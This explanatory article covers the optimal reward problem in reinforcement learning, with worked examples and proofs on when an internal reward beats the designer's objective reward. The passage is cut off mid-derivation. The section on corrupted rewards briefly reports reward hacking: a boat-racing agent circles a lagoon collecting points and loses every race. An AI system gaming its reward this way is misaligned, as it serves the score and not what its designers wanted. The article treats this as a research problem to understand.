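# Can learned internal rewards outperform a confounded reward, and under what conditions?

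## What is a confounded reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs choose actions to collect as much as possible of a numerical signal, the reward. The designer normally writes one reward function and uses it both to judge the program's behaviour and as the program's goal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) named this arrangement "confounded reward" in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They asked whether a designer might do better to judge behaviour by one reward function and give the program another, and argued that the answer is often yes when the program has limited computing power. The term can also suggest two different problems, a wrong reward signal and a statistical bias in recorded data, and the answer is different for those.

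### Agents, rewards and returns

The *agent* is the program that chooses actions, and its *environment* is everything it cannot change at will. At each time step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment produces the next observation, often partly at random. The *history* is the record of all observations and actions. Most methods compress the history into a *state*, a summary meant to keep everything from the past that is relevant to the future. If it does, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, and the problem is a Markov decision process. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. For a chess program, the state is the board position, an action is a legal move, and the opponent is part of the environment.

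A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the *return* is those numbers accumulated over time. The accumulation can be a plain total over a fixed lifetime, an average per step, or a discounted sum:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With the common choice of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite even when the interaction never ends.

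Some agents plan. They hold a model of the environment and look ahead some number of steps for the action with the best predicted return. Others learn by trial and error. In Q-learning, a method that several of the early experiments on internal rewards used, the agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each being the return it expects after taking action a in state s. When the action leads to a new state s′ and brings reward r, the agent revises the entry:

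Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

The learning rate α sets how far one new experience shifts the old estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it acts at random so that it keeps learning about the other actions. In a Markov decision process, Q-learning with suitable settings and unlimited time converges to the best policy for whatever reward it receives. An agent with a short life, or a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, may end up far from that policy. A designer choosing a reward function therefore has to consider both which policy is best under that reward and which policy this particular agent will reach.

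### One function, two jobs

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral thesis that developed the 2010 paper, describes the two roles of a reward function. The function records the designer's preferences, so it determines which behaviour counts as good. It also guides the agent's learning or planning, so changing it changes what the agent does. The objective reward, R_O, is the function that scores behaviour, and the internal reward, R, is the function that the agent tries to maximise. The reward is confounded when R = R_O. Sorg and colleagues say that giving the agent any other R breaks the confound.

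An agent's reward function can be seen as a setting that the designer chooses, much like its learning rate. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows reward coming from the environment, as if from an outside critic, but Sorg points out that such a critic rarely exists. In practice the designer builds the critic along with the rest of the machine, and even where an outside signal does exist, someone has to decide that the agent will treat it as reward.

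The thesis illustrates the choice with chess. A designer wants a program that wins as often as possible, and the obvious reward is a positive number for a win and a negative one for a loss. This reward is very sparse because it comes only once, at the end of a game. A planner that looks a few moves ahead therefore finds no reward from most positions, and a learner has to work out which of its many moves deserved the credit. The designer might therefore also reward the program for capturing the opponent's queen. Capturing the queen is not the designer's goal, but it usually helps to win, and the extra reward arrives earlier and more often.

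Capturing the queen usually helps a chess program win, but a program with too large a bonus for doing so may walk into traps to take the queen, and lose. How reasonable a reward looks is therefore a poor guide to how well it works. The designer has to let the agent play using that reward and count the wins.

All this assumes that the designer knows what counts as success. Sorg states this assumption and sets aside cases where it fails, such as a self-driving car whose designer penalises crashes and rewards arrival, then discovers that the car drives on the shoulder because the reward included no penalty for doing so. Finding out what people want is a separate research problem, called preference elicitation. In the chess example, the designer knows the goal is to win, and the only open question is which reward to give the program.

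### The optimal reward problem

Counting the wins under each possible reward and keeping the best one is, in essence, the whole of what Sorg calls the optimal reward problem:

R* = argmax_{R ∈ 𝓡} U(R)

𝓡 is the set of candidate internal reward functions the designer is willing to consider, and it may be small or large. For each candidate R, an agent runs in the environment with R as its internal reward, while its other features (learning rule, memory, planning depth and so on) stay fixed. Because chance plays a part, the run could produce many different histories. Each history's score is the total objective reward R_O accumulated along it. The objective return, U(R), is the average of these scores, weighted by the probability of each history. The argmax selects the candidate with the highest U, which is called R*.

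The internal reward R affects which histories occur because it steers the agent, but every candidate is scored with R_O. Suppose a designer tries three internal rewards for the chess program over 1,000 games each, with an objective reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The program wins 480 games when it is rewarded only for wins, and 560 when it also gets a small bonus for capturing the queen. When it is rewarded only for capturing queens, it captures 900 of them but wins 310 games. The estimates of U are then 0.48, 0.56 and 0.31 wins per game, because captured queens don't count toward R_O.

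The agent and the designer may also add up reward differently. In much of this work, the agent discounts with γ = 0.99 because its algorithm needs a discount factor or works better with one, while the designer counts successes.

By this definition, if the candidate set includes the confounded reward R_O, the best candidate cannot score below it. R* also depends on the agent and its environment. For example, a queen bonus might greatly help a chess program that searches three moves ahead, but it would not help one that could search every line to the end of the game. Designers can seldom find R* exactly, so Sorg's experiments, like most later ones, use an approximation.

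### Evolution as the designer

The idea began as a question about animals. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) notes that the theory of reinforcement learning takes rewards as given and doesn't explain where they come from. In animals they come from evolution, which has wired in pleasures and pains that bear on reproductive success. The paper therefore treats evolution as the designer. A fitness function scores each possible life history, and the optimal reward function is the one that gives a learning animal the highest expected fitness across the range of environments it might be born into. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) restates the definition as an equation with the same form as the one above, with fitness as the objective. This version averages over many environments where Sorg's has one, but the difference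 is only formal because, as Sorg remarks, a range of environments is equivalent to a single environment that begins with a random choice among them.

In their 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal in a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the animal was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and ran a Q-learning agent for 75,000 steps under each. The obvious choice, a translation of fitness into reward, has one value for eating and another for everything else. Many reward functions beat the best of that kind, and all of them penalized thirst. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry. Fitness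 peaked at this gap of 0.04, and rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive left the animal with plenty of water but too little food. The experimenters chose the best learning and exploration rates separately for each reward function, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the advantage.

In a harder case from the 2010 paper, a simulated animal lives for 20,000 steps among boxes that contain food only during the second 10,000. It cannot raise its fitness, and so gets no objective reward, during the first half of its life. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions, and the best one they found made a half-open box less unpleasant than a shut one for a hungry animal. Under that reward, the animal plays with the empty boxes, so it already knows how to reach and open them when the food appears. Singh and colleagues suggest that what people call intrinsic motivation, doing something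 for its own sake, may just be a reward linked to fitness less directly than eating is.

Economists had reached a similar view in a different way. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why people care about food, sex and many other things when evolution selects only for descendants. In their model, an agent uses imperfect signals to judge whether accepting an option, such as a meal, gives a better chance of success than refusing it. Evolution can attach utility to success alone, which corresponds to the confounded reward, or to both success and the act of accepting. They show that utility for success alone is best if the agent processes its signals flawlessly, and otherwise only by coincidence. Evolution can adjust what a brain likes more easily than it can build in the right knowledge of the world.

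Samuelson and Swinkels use the fear of snakes to show how an apparently irrational preference can aid survival. Suppose a walk through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and the walker notices nothing the other 999 times. Suppose also that a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater very ill. The mushroom is twice as deadly per encounter, yet people fear snakes far more. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because people tend to learn from their mistakes about mushrooms. Someone who wrongly thinks a mushroom is harmless will almost certainly survive the first meal and never repeat it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning, keeps crossing, and has only about a 37 percent chance of being alive after 1,000 crossings. A built-in fear that persists despite reassurance protects that person from an error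 that experience would not reveal in time. The figures are invented, so the example explains how such a fear could evolve but doesn't prove that it evolved this way. Sorg took it as the natural counterpart of his own claim, with survival as the objective and fear as a part of the internal reward that makes up for something the agent is bad at.

### Two other problems that go by similar names

So far, the objective reward has been a sound measure of what the designer wants. When the reward itself is wrong, the usual term is "corrupted" rather than "confounded". *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. In one of its examples, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a small lagoon, hitting the same targets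 for points and losing every race. Searching over internal rewards does not by itself fix this, because if U counts points, the winning candidate may be the one that makes the boat circle most efficiently.

The remaining sense comes from statistics, where a confounder is a hidden common cause of two things that an observer is trying to relate. This sense matters when an agent learns from records of someone else's decisions. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) write P(y | x) for the chance of outcome y among cases where someone was observed to take action x, and P(y | do(x)) for the chance of y if the agent intervenes and takes x. *Confounding* here is a difference between these two probabilities.

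In a hypothetical hospital, half of the patients have a mild form of a disease and half have a severe form. A drug helps both groups, raising the recovery rate from 80 to 90 percent in mild cases and from 30 to 50 percent in severe ones. Doctors can see how ill a patient is, and they give the drug to 90 percent of severe cases but only 10 percent of mild ones. The hospital's records omit severity and show that 54 percent of treated patients recovered, against 75 percent of untreated ones. A program trained on these records would estimate that the drug does harm. But 70 percent of patients would recover if the hospital treated everyone, and 55 percent if it treated no one. This differs from a corrupted reward because every recovery is recorded correctly. The program's error is to attribute the effect of the hidden severity to the drug.

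*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general form, a "confounded Markov decision process", in which an unobserved variable affects the action, the reward and the next state in the recorded data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the naive estimate of a policy's value is biased if the hidden variable alters how states follow one another in the records. More records of the same kind do not remove the bias. For one class of problems with a hidden context, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) showed that observational data alone cannot determine the reward part of the calculation, and recovered it using proxies, observable quantities that carry information about the hidden context.

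Whether a different internal reward helps in this setting depends on how the designer estimates U. If the agent acts for itself in the real environment, without access to the hidden variable, its choices cannot depend on that variable, so counting its successes gives a fair estimate. If the designer has only the records, the scores of all the candidates may be biased, and the search can pick the wrong one. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) connects the two lines of research. It starts from records whose makers had information that the learning agent lacks, and uses reward shaping, which adds extra reward to guide learning, to cope with the hidden influence. The altered reward there compensates for misleading data, whereas in the work of Sorg, Singh and Lewis it compensates for the agent's limits.

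## What does the basic proof guarantee, and what must the candidates include?

A designer who searches for an internal reward might end up with a worse agent than the conventional one. A short theorem shows that the best candidate cannot be worse, provided that the objective reward is itself one of the candidates. Singh and colleagues built this condition into their 2010 definition of the problem, and Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, gave the result its most compact form:

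If R_O ∈ 𝓡, then U(R*) ≥ U(R_O) for every agent and every environment.

The proof assumes a fixed agent and environment, so every candidate R has a single score, U(R). R* has the highest score. Since R_O is one of the candidates, its score cannot exceed that of R*.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works, so the agent may plan or learn. Its environment also need not be a Markov decision process. Sorg points out that the guarantee still holds when the agent and the designer add up reward differently. The baseline is then the same agent given R_O, with its own way of adding up reward. The 2010 paper by Sorg and colleagues uses a slightly different baseline. Its candidates are return functions, each combining a reward with a rule for accumulating it, and the set must contain the designer's own combination.

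An infinite candidate set may have no best candidate. Suppose the candidates score 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. Then R* does not exist, but the designer can pick a candidate that scores as close to 1 as desired, and can always fall back on R_O.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem does not guarantee any gain. If R_O is the only candidate, the theorem holds but no improvement is possible, and an agent that ignores its reward gets the same score with every candidate. A strict improvement, which Bratman and colleagues call "weak mitigation", requires further conditions on the agent.

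The theorem is also about the best candidate, R*, which designers can seldom find exactly. Suppose that R_O scores 0.40, and that the designer tries 50 of the set's 10,000 candidates and keeps the best, which scores 0.37. The set contained a candidate at least as good as R_O, but the designer now has a worse agent. A simple precaution is to score R_O as well and keep it unless another candidate beats it. Even a very poor search then does no harm beyond the computation it uses, provided the scores are exact. If they are estimated from a few runs, a worse candidate can still replace R_O by luck.

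The guarantee holds for "every agent and every environment" in the sense that, for each combination of the two, the best candidate is at least as good as R_O. This does not mean that a single candidate is at least as good as R_O everywhere.

Sorg demonstrated the difference in a simulated world with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm was worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish was worth 1.0, but to catch a fish the Q-learning agent had to carry a worm to the water without eating it. Sorg searched for the best internal reward separately for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, so in lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps it had too little time left to benefit from fishing. The best reward found for those lifetimes strongly favoured worms and heavily penalised fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences. For lifetimes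 of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms. An agent given the reward for a 25,000-step lifetime in a much longer one would keep eating worms long after fishing had become worthwhile.

The lifetime at which the best reward switched also depended on the agent's exploration rate. An agent that acts at random more often is more likely to eat its bait on the way to the water, so it must live longer for fishing to be worthwhile.

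A reward tuned for one environment can sometimes work well in another. Sorg and colleagues tuned rewards for two small grid worlds, each with one area that the agent could not model correctly, and then swapped them. In one of the worlds, the agent earned 0.0782 per step with the reward tuned for the other world, compared with 0.0806 with the reward tuned for that world and 0.0335 with the objective reward. But the two worlds were similar, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

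Finally, the guarantee applies to average performance across environments. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of two environments, and R_O scores 0.50 in each. Another candidate scores 0.90 in the first and 0.30 in the second, for an average of 0.60. The search correctly prefers that candidate, although an agent that faces the second environment would have done better with R_O.

### Must the set contain the objective reward?

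Consider one fixed agent in one fixed environment, with three possible internal rewards:

U(R_O) = 0.40, U(R_1) = 0.55, U(R_2) = 0.30

If the candidate set is {R_2}, the best candidate scores 0.30, and the designer would have done better without the search. The theorem's conclusion can therefore fail when R_O is missing. If the set is {R_1, R_2}, R_O is still missing, but the best candidate scores 0.55, which is higher than R_O's score. So for this agent, including R_O is sufficient but not necessary. The set needs at least one candidate R with U(R) ≥ U(R_O), meaning that the agent behaves at least as well with R as with R_O.

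This weaker condition is harder to use because checking it requires knowing the scores, whereas a designer can check whether R_O is in the set before running anything.

The original condition, that the candidates include R_O, is also necessary if the guarantee is to hold for every agent. In any environment where some behaviour scores higher than another, an agent could behave in the better way when its internal reward is exactly R_O and in the worse way otherwise. Every other candidate would then do worse than R_O, so any set without R_O fails. Nobody would build such an agent, but the definitions allow it because they don't restrict how an agent's behaviour depends on its reward. A designer who wants to leave out R_O therefore has to know something about the agent.

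For an agent that computes an exactly optimal policy, it is enough to include a reward equivalent to R_O. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper on measuring the distance between reward functions, use a theorem that identifies these equivalents. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

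- multiplying the reward by a positive number;
- potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state;
- moving reward between the possible next states without changing the expected reward for any state and action.

As an example of the last change, suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both states is equivalent to a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. If the designer and the planner discount in the same way, an exact planner does equally well with R_O or any of its equivalents.

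A limited agent may learn differently from two rewards that express the same preferences. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the discounted return of every policy by c/(1−γ), so it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This is potential-based shaping with Φ equal to −c/(1−γ) in every state. But the constant does change how a Q-learning agent explores if all its estimates start at zero. If most rewards become slightly negative, actions the agent has tried look worse than actions it hasn't, so it tries more of the untried ones. Sorg tested shifted versions of the objective reward, R_O, in the fishing world. The best version gave a slightly positive reward for eating a worm when the agent's lifetime was below about 40,000 steps, and a slightly negative one when it was longer.

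### Does a close approximation suffice?

A designer may have a candidate that is nearly the same as R_O, perhaps because of rounding. For an exact planner, the possible loss has a simple bound. Suppose that the candidate R differs from R_O by at most δ at every step, and that both the planner and the designer discount with factor γ. Write J_O(π) for the expected discounted objective reward of a policy π, and J_R(π) for the same quantity measured with R. For any one policy, the two can differ by at most

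δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1−γ)

Now let π_O be the policy the planner chooses when given R_O, and π_R the policy it chooses when given R. Then:

J_O(π_R) ≥ J_R(π_R) − δ/(1−γ)

J_R(π_R) ≥ J_R(π_O)

J_R(π_O) ≥ J_O(π_O) − δ/(1−γ)

The outer two lines apply the bound just derived, and the middle line holds because π_R is optimal for R. Together they give J_O(π_R) ≥ J_O(π_O) − 2δ/(1−γ), so the planner loses at most 2δ/(1−γ) by using R.

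With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2. If the objective reward can be as high as 1 at every step, the highest possible return is 100, so a loss of 2 is small. But if the agent earns a single reward of 1 at the end of a chess game, its return is at most 1, so the bound is useless.

The loss can come close to the bound. Suppose a planner must choose between an option that gives a reward of 0.519 per step forever and one that gives 0.500. The candidate's values are 0.01 too low for the first and 0.01 too high for the second, so the options appear to give 0.509 and 0.510. The planner picks the second and loses 0.019 per step, for a total discounted loss of 1.9.

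Closeness therefore has to be judged against the size of the rewards. In an extreme example from Skalse and colleagues, multiplying a reward function by a tiny number ε and by −ε gives two functions that are almost identical numerically but rank the policies in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward function by a million gives a very distant function with the same ranking. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance that ignores both shaping and positive scaling and yields a bound on what an optimal planner loses. Skalse and colleagues prove a bound for their own distances that covers other policies as well as optimal ones.

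The middle line of the derivation may not hold for a limited agent. Such an agent may not find the best policy for R, and the policy it finds may be worse, even measured by R, than the one it would have found with R_O. The bound still holds if the middle line does, but that line can fail badly, as in the following example.

Suppose a planner that looks two steps ahead must choose between two passages and cannot turn back from either. The left passage gives no reward for three steps, then a reward of 1 at every step forever. The right passage leads to a dead end with no reward. With R_O, the planner finds no reward within two steps in either direction and chooses at random, as the planners in Sorg's experiments do when actions tie. It goes left half the time, for an average discounted return of about 48.5 with γ = 0.99. If the first step on the right earns a bonus of 0.000001, the planner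 always goes right and its objective return falls to zero. For an exact planner, the bound would have limited the loss to 0.0002. The same bonus on the left would have raised the return to about 97.

Exact planners can change their behaviour just as abruptly, but without the same harm. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a paper motivated by language-model training, proves that if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the planner from one to the other. If the planner picks at random among m tied actions, a tiny change can make it choose one of them every time. But the paper also shows that the best achievable return after each action moves by at most δ/(1−γ). An exact planner that switches between tied actions loses nothing under the original reward, because those actions were equally good. At the fork, by contrast, the actions tied only because the short-sighted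 planner did not look far enough ahead.

Xu proves that entropy regularization, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, makes the optimal policy change gradually as the reward changes, though the agent gives up some return. This might make close approximations safer, but the result is about optimal policies and does not directly cover a planner with a short horizon.

Learning agents can also be sensitive to small differences in reward. For Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty animal, only a narrow range of thirst penalties beat the rewards based on fitness alone. So for a limited agent, it is safer to include R_O itself among the candidates than a reward close to it.

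### How to include the objective reward

Including R_O is usually easy. Sorg and colleagues built many of their candidates as weighted sums of features, measurable quantities that might be worth rewarding. In an experiment with a simulated bird that eats worms, the candidates had the form:

R = β_O φ_O + β_c φ_c

The objective feature φ_O is the objective reward itself, 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The other feature is φ_c = 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. It is 0 for an action taken one step ago and 0.9 for one taken ten steps ago, so a positive weight on it encourages the bird to try actions it has not taken recently. Setting β_O = 1 and β_c = 0 gives R_O. The designer can add any number of features, and the set will still contain R_O as long as it allows a weight of 1 on the objective feature and 0 on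 the rest.

The search must also test the weights (1, 0). Sorg and colleagues sampled only weights whose squares add up to 1, because multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change what these planners do. The weights (1, 0) meet this condition, but sampling may miss them, so a careful designer adds them by hand. A nearby pair such as (0.999, 0.045) can produce different behavior, because when the worm is too far away for the planner's lookahead to reach, the objective feature is zero along every path it checks. Even a tiny weight on the other feature then determines where the bird goes.

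A coarse grid can leave out the objective reward in a similar way. In the fishing world, Sorg tried 39 values for each of three levels of hunger, with steps of 0.01 near zero. This grid included the 0.04 that the designer assigned to worms. A grid with steps of 0.1 throughout would have skipped 0.04, so the theorem would not have applied.

Sometimes R_O cannot be an internal reward. Singh and colleagues require that the agent be able to represent every candidate, and an agent cannot compute a reward from something it never observes. For example, a shop owner might judge a robot by whether customers come back the following month, which the robot has no way of knowing. The owner can still use that standard to score different internal rewards, but cannot give it to the robot as its reward, so there is no confounded agent for the best candidate to match or beat.

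### Comparing classes of agents

The reasoning behind the theorem also applies to other design choices. The best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any of its subsets. Sorg and colleagues used this in 2010 to compare six kinds of agent. They used θ for all the settings other than the reward, including learning rate and planning depth. The six kinds combined three ways of choosing θ with two ways of choosing the reward.

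A chess program illustrates the six classes. Suppose the designer normally has the program search two moves deep, the available computer can search to any depth up to four, and an unlimited computer could search to the end of the game. The internal reward is either R_O, which counts only wins, or the better of R_O and a version that adds a bonus for capturing the queen. The win rates in the table are invented.

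| Internal reward | Designer's usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_O | A: 0.40 | B: 0.60 | C: 0.90 |
| Best in the candidate set | D: 0.55 | E: 0.65 | F: 0.90 |

Moving to the right in the table enlarges the set of settings, and moving down enlarges the set of rewards from R_O alone to the whole candidate set. The scores must therefore satisfy:

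A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E

The basic theorem compares A and D. This comparison and the one between B and E both depend on the candidate set containing R_O. Without R_O in the set, the comparisons along each row would still hold, but D could fall below A, and E below B.

The ordering doesn't rank B against D. In the example, searching two moves deeper helps more than adding the queen bonus, but with other numbers the bonus would help more. A designer therefore can't tell from the nested sets alone which improvement to try first.

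Sorg and colleagues also conjectured that E and F perform equally well. They reasoned that an unlimited agent can already maximise the objective return without a different reward, but this reason fits C and F rather than E and F. Sorg's thesis states the equality for the corresponding pair. This equality follows because the papers define unlimited settings as allowing every possible behaviour, so whatever an agent does under some other reward, another agent could do under R_O.

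The thesis replaced the six classes with four. It dropped the first column of settings, since one fixed choice of θ is just a set with a single member, and it changed the letters:

| Internal reward | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|
| R_O | A: bounded-conventional | B: unbounded-conventional |
| Best in the candidate set | C: bounded-optimal | D: unbounded-optimal |

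Here the ordering is A ≤ B ≤ D and A ≤ C ≤ D, with B and D equal. The most important comparison for a designer is A with C in this table, or B with E in the earlier one. Each of these agents has the best settings available to the designer, so a strict gain could not come from tuning the settings alone.

The 2010 experiments made an easier comparison. Finding the best settings was intractable, so Sorg and colleagues mostly fixed θ at a reasonable value and compared agents A and D from the six-agent table. A gain at that value might not carry over to better settings. In the chess example, the queen bonus adds 0.15 to the win rate at a depth of two moves but only 0.05 at a depth of four, and it could have added nothing there. The experiment with the hungry and thirsty animal tuned the settings separately for each reward, so it came closer to comparing B with E.

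## When does a different reward do strictly better?

When the objective reward R_O is among the candidates, the best candidate does at least as well as R_O, but not necessarily better. Another candidate does strictly better only if the agent falls short of the best possible behaviour when it pursues R_O, and that candidate leads it to better behaviour.

### Unlimited agents gain nothing

An unlimited agent achieves the highest possible objective return when its internal reward is R_O. Write U_max for that return, the maximum over every way of behaving in the environment. If R_O is in the candidate set, then:

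U_max = U(R_O) ≤ U(R*) ≤ U_max

The equality holds by the definition of an unlimited agent. The first inequality is the basic guarantee, and the second holds because no behaviour can score above the maximum. So U(R*) = U(R_O), and an unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward.

Sorg and colleagues first conjectured this equality for whole classes of agents. Bratman and colleagues state it for one agent in one environment, which is more useful because whether an agent is limited depends on the environment. For example, a planner that looks three moves ahead is limited only in puzzles that take more than three moves.

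An agent needs more than a fast computer to be unlimited. In a single environment, U_max is the score of an agent that acts from the first step as if it knew the environment. Even an ideal learner, which starts with correct probabilities for the environments it might face and explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, usually spends time finding out which one it is in. It is unlimited on average across those environments, but in any one of them a reward that guides it toward better behavior could still help.

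The argument also assumes that the agent adds up reward as the designer does. Suppose the designer sums rewards without discounting, but the agent plans with γ = 0.5 and must choose between a reward of 1 at its first step and a reward of 3 at its third. The agent values the later reward at 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so it takes the 1 and earns a third of what it could, even though it plans exactly. If the internal reward raises the 3 to 5, the agent values it at 1.25 and waits, and the designer gets 3. Such a mismatch need not do harm, but it means that exact planning no longer ensures that the agent is unlimited.

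### Reachable behaviours

With the agent and environment fixed, each candidate reward R produces one behaviour, including any learning along the way. Weak mitigation, U(R*) > U(R_O), holds exactly when some candidate R produces a behaviour with a higher objective return than the one R_O produces. This condition does not account for how hard that reward is to find.

The set of reachable behaviours can be very large. Sorg shows how to make a planner follow any fixed rule by giving a reward of 0 for the action the rule prescribes and −1 for every other action. A planner that looks at least one step ahead obeys the rule even if its model of the world is badly wrong, because each departure lowers its total reward by 1.

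A theorem in the thesis extends this to planners that choose partly at random, favouring actions with higher computed values. The designer picks a desired value C(o, a) for each observation o and action a, and sets:

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ_{o′} T(o′ | o, a) max_b C(o′, b)

T is the planner's own model, which gives the probability of each next observation o′. The planner values an action by adding the action's reward to the discounted value of what the model predicts will follow. The subtracted term cancels that discounted value and leaves C(o, a), however inaccurate the model is.

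Such a table of rewards allows a strict improvement whenever some rule of this kind outperforms the planner using R_O. But a designer who could fill in the table by hand would already know the good behaviour and could program it directly. Changing the reward is more useful when a small set of candidate rewards, built without that knowledge, still includes one that leads to better behaviour than R_O does.

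### A planner in four cells

In a simple example, an agent moves left or right along a line of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. Each run starts in cell 0, where moving left leaves it in place, and ends when the agent reaches food in cell 3, which gives an objective reward of 1. The designer counts food per step over many runs, so U is 1 divided by the average length of a run. The agent has a correct model, but it looks only one step ahead and breaks ties at random.

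With R_O, the planner finds no reward within reach of cell 0 or cell 1, so it wanders. From cell 2 it finds the food and takes it. Let E₀, E₁ and E₂ be the average number of steps to the food from each cell:

E₂ = 1

E₁ = 1 + ½E₀ + ½E₂

E₀ = 1 + ½E₀ + ½E₁

The last equation simplifies to E₀ = E₁ + 2. Putting this and E₂ = 1 into the middle equation gives E₁ = 2.5 + ½E₁, so E₁ = 5 and E₀ = 7.

A different reward adds a bonus of 0.1 times the number of the cell the agent enters. Moving right then earns 0.1 from cell 0, 0.2 from cell 1 and 1.3 from cell 2, while moving left earns 0, 0 and 0.1. The planner always moves right and reaches the food in 3 steps, the fewest possible. U rises from 1/7 to 1/3, so the bonus weakly mitigates the planner's short sight.

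The same method gives the results for other planning depths, with a discount factor of 0.99:

| Steps of lookahead | Average run with R_O | Average run with the bonus | Steps saved by the better reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | never reaches the food | 0 |

A planner with no lookahead treats every action as a tie, so no reward can change what it does. A planner with three steps of lookahead already takes the shortest route with R_O alone. With one or two steps, the planner doesn't take the shortest route with R_O alone, but a different reward can improve its choices.

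The bottom row also shows that a reward that helps one planner can make a better planner fail. In cell 2, the three-step planner can eat at once for 1.3, or it can step back to cell 1, return to cell 2 and then eat, which it values at 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.99² × 1.3, or about 1.57. It steps back, and it makes the same choice each time it returns to cell 2, so it never eats. A designer who upgrades the planner therefore has to choose the reward again.

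The three-step planner also needs its discount factor. Without one, eating now and eating after the detour are both worth 1 under R_O, so the planner picks at random in cell 2 and takes 5 steps on average, one more than the two-step planner. Sorg gave depth-limited planners a discount for this reason, and noted that adding one is also a way of designing the agent's goal.

Sorg and colleagues found that the gain in their own planning experiment was also largest at intermediate depths, and they expected the same pattern for other limits on the agent. By definition, there is no gain at either extreme, because an unlimited agent has no room to improve and an agent that cannot respond to reward behaves the same way whatever reward it is given. The definitions don't guarantee a single peak between these extremes.

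### Which limits open a gap?

Limited planning depth is the simplest case. The bonus in the four cells gives the planner a nearby reward that substitutes for food beyond its horizon. Other limits work differently, and some would remain even if the agent could plan arbitrarily far ahead.

One limitation is how the agent uses its observations. In one of Sorg's experiments, a simulated bird finds out where a worm is only by landing on it. To behave optimally, the bird must remember which places it has already checked, but it treats its current view as the complete state and keeps returning to the same spot. A reward for actions it has not taken recently counteracts this. Computing that reward requires a record of past actions, so part of the benefit comes from giving the bird a small memory. Poor sensors alone would not create a gap, because U_max covers only behaviours that depend on what the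 agent has observed, and an unlimited agent with the same sensors would be equally uninformed.

A planner with a wrong model can choose plans that work in the model but fail in the real world. Sorg built a world with a dark room covering two cells that the agent cannot tell apart. The agent's model, learned from experience, predicts that entering on one side will sometimes lead out the other, so the agent keeps going in and out of the same door. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because every plan relies on the same wrong prediction. Adding a penalty to the reward for visiting places where the model predicts badly makes the agent go around the room. This is probably not the best possible route, but it is much better than going in and out of the same door.

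A different reward can do strictly better when the learner uses function approximation, storing one estimate for a whole group of similar states. Sorg and colleagues studied this with Acrobot, a standard test problem in which a program swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line. Their Q-learning agent divided each angle and speed into k ranges. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every value of k they tried except 2, where the estimates were too crude for the agent to make use of the height.

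Learning time is the limit with the clearest recent proof of a strict gain. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models with rewards. These methods make an output more likely if it scores above the current average. In the simplest version, the model answers a single prompt, and each possible output y has a score called a logit, which determines its probability π(y). If V is the current average reward and outputs share no features, then:

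rate of change of y's logit = π(y) × [r(y) − V]

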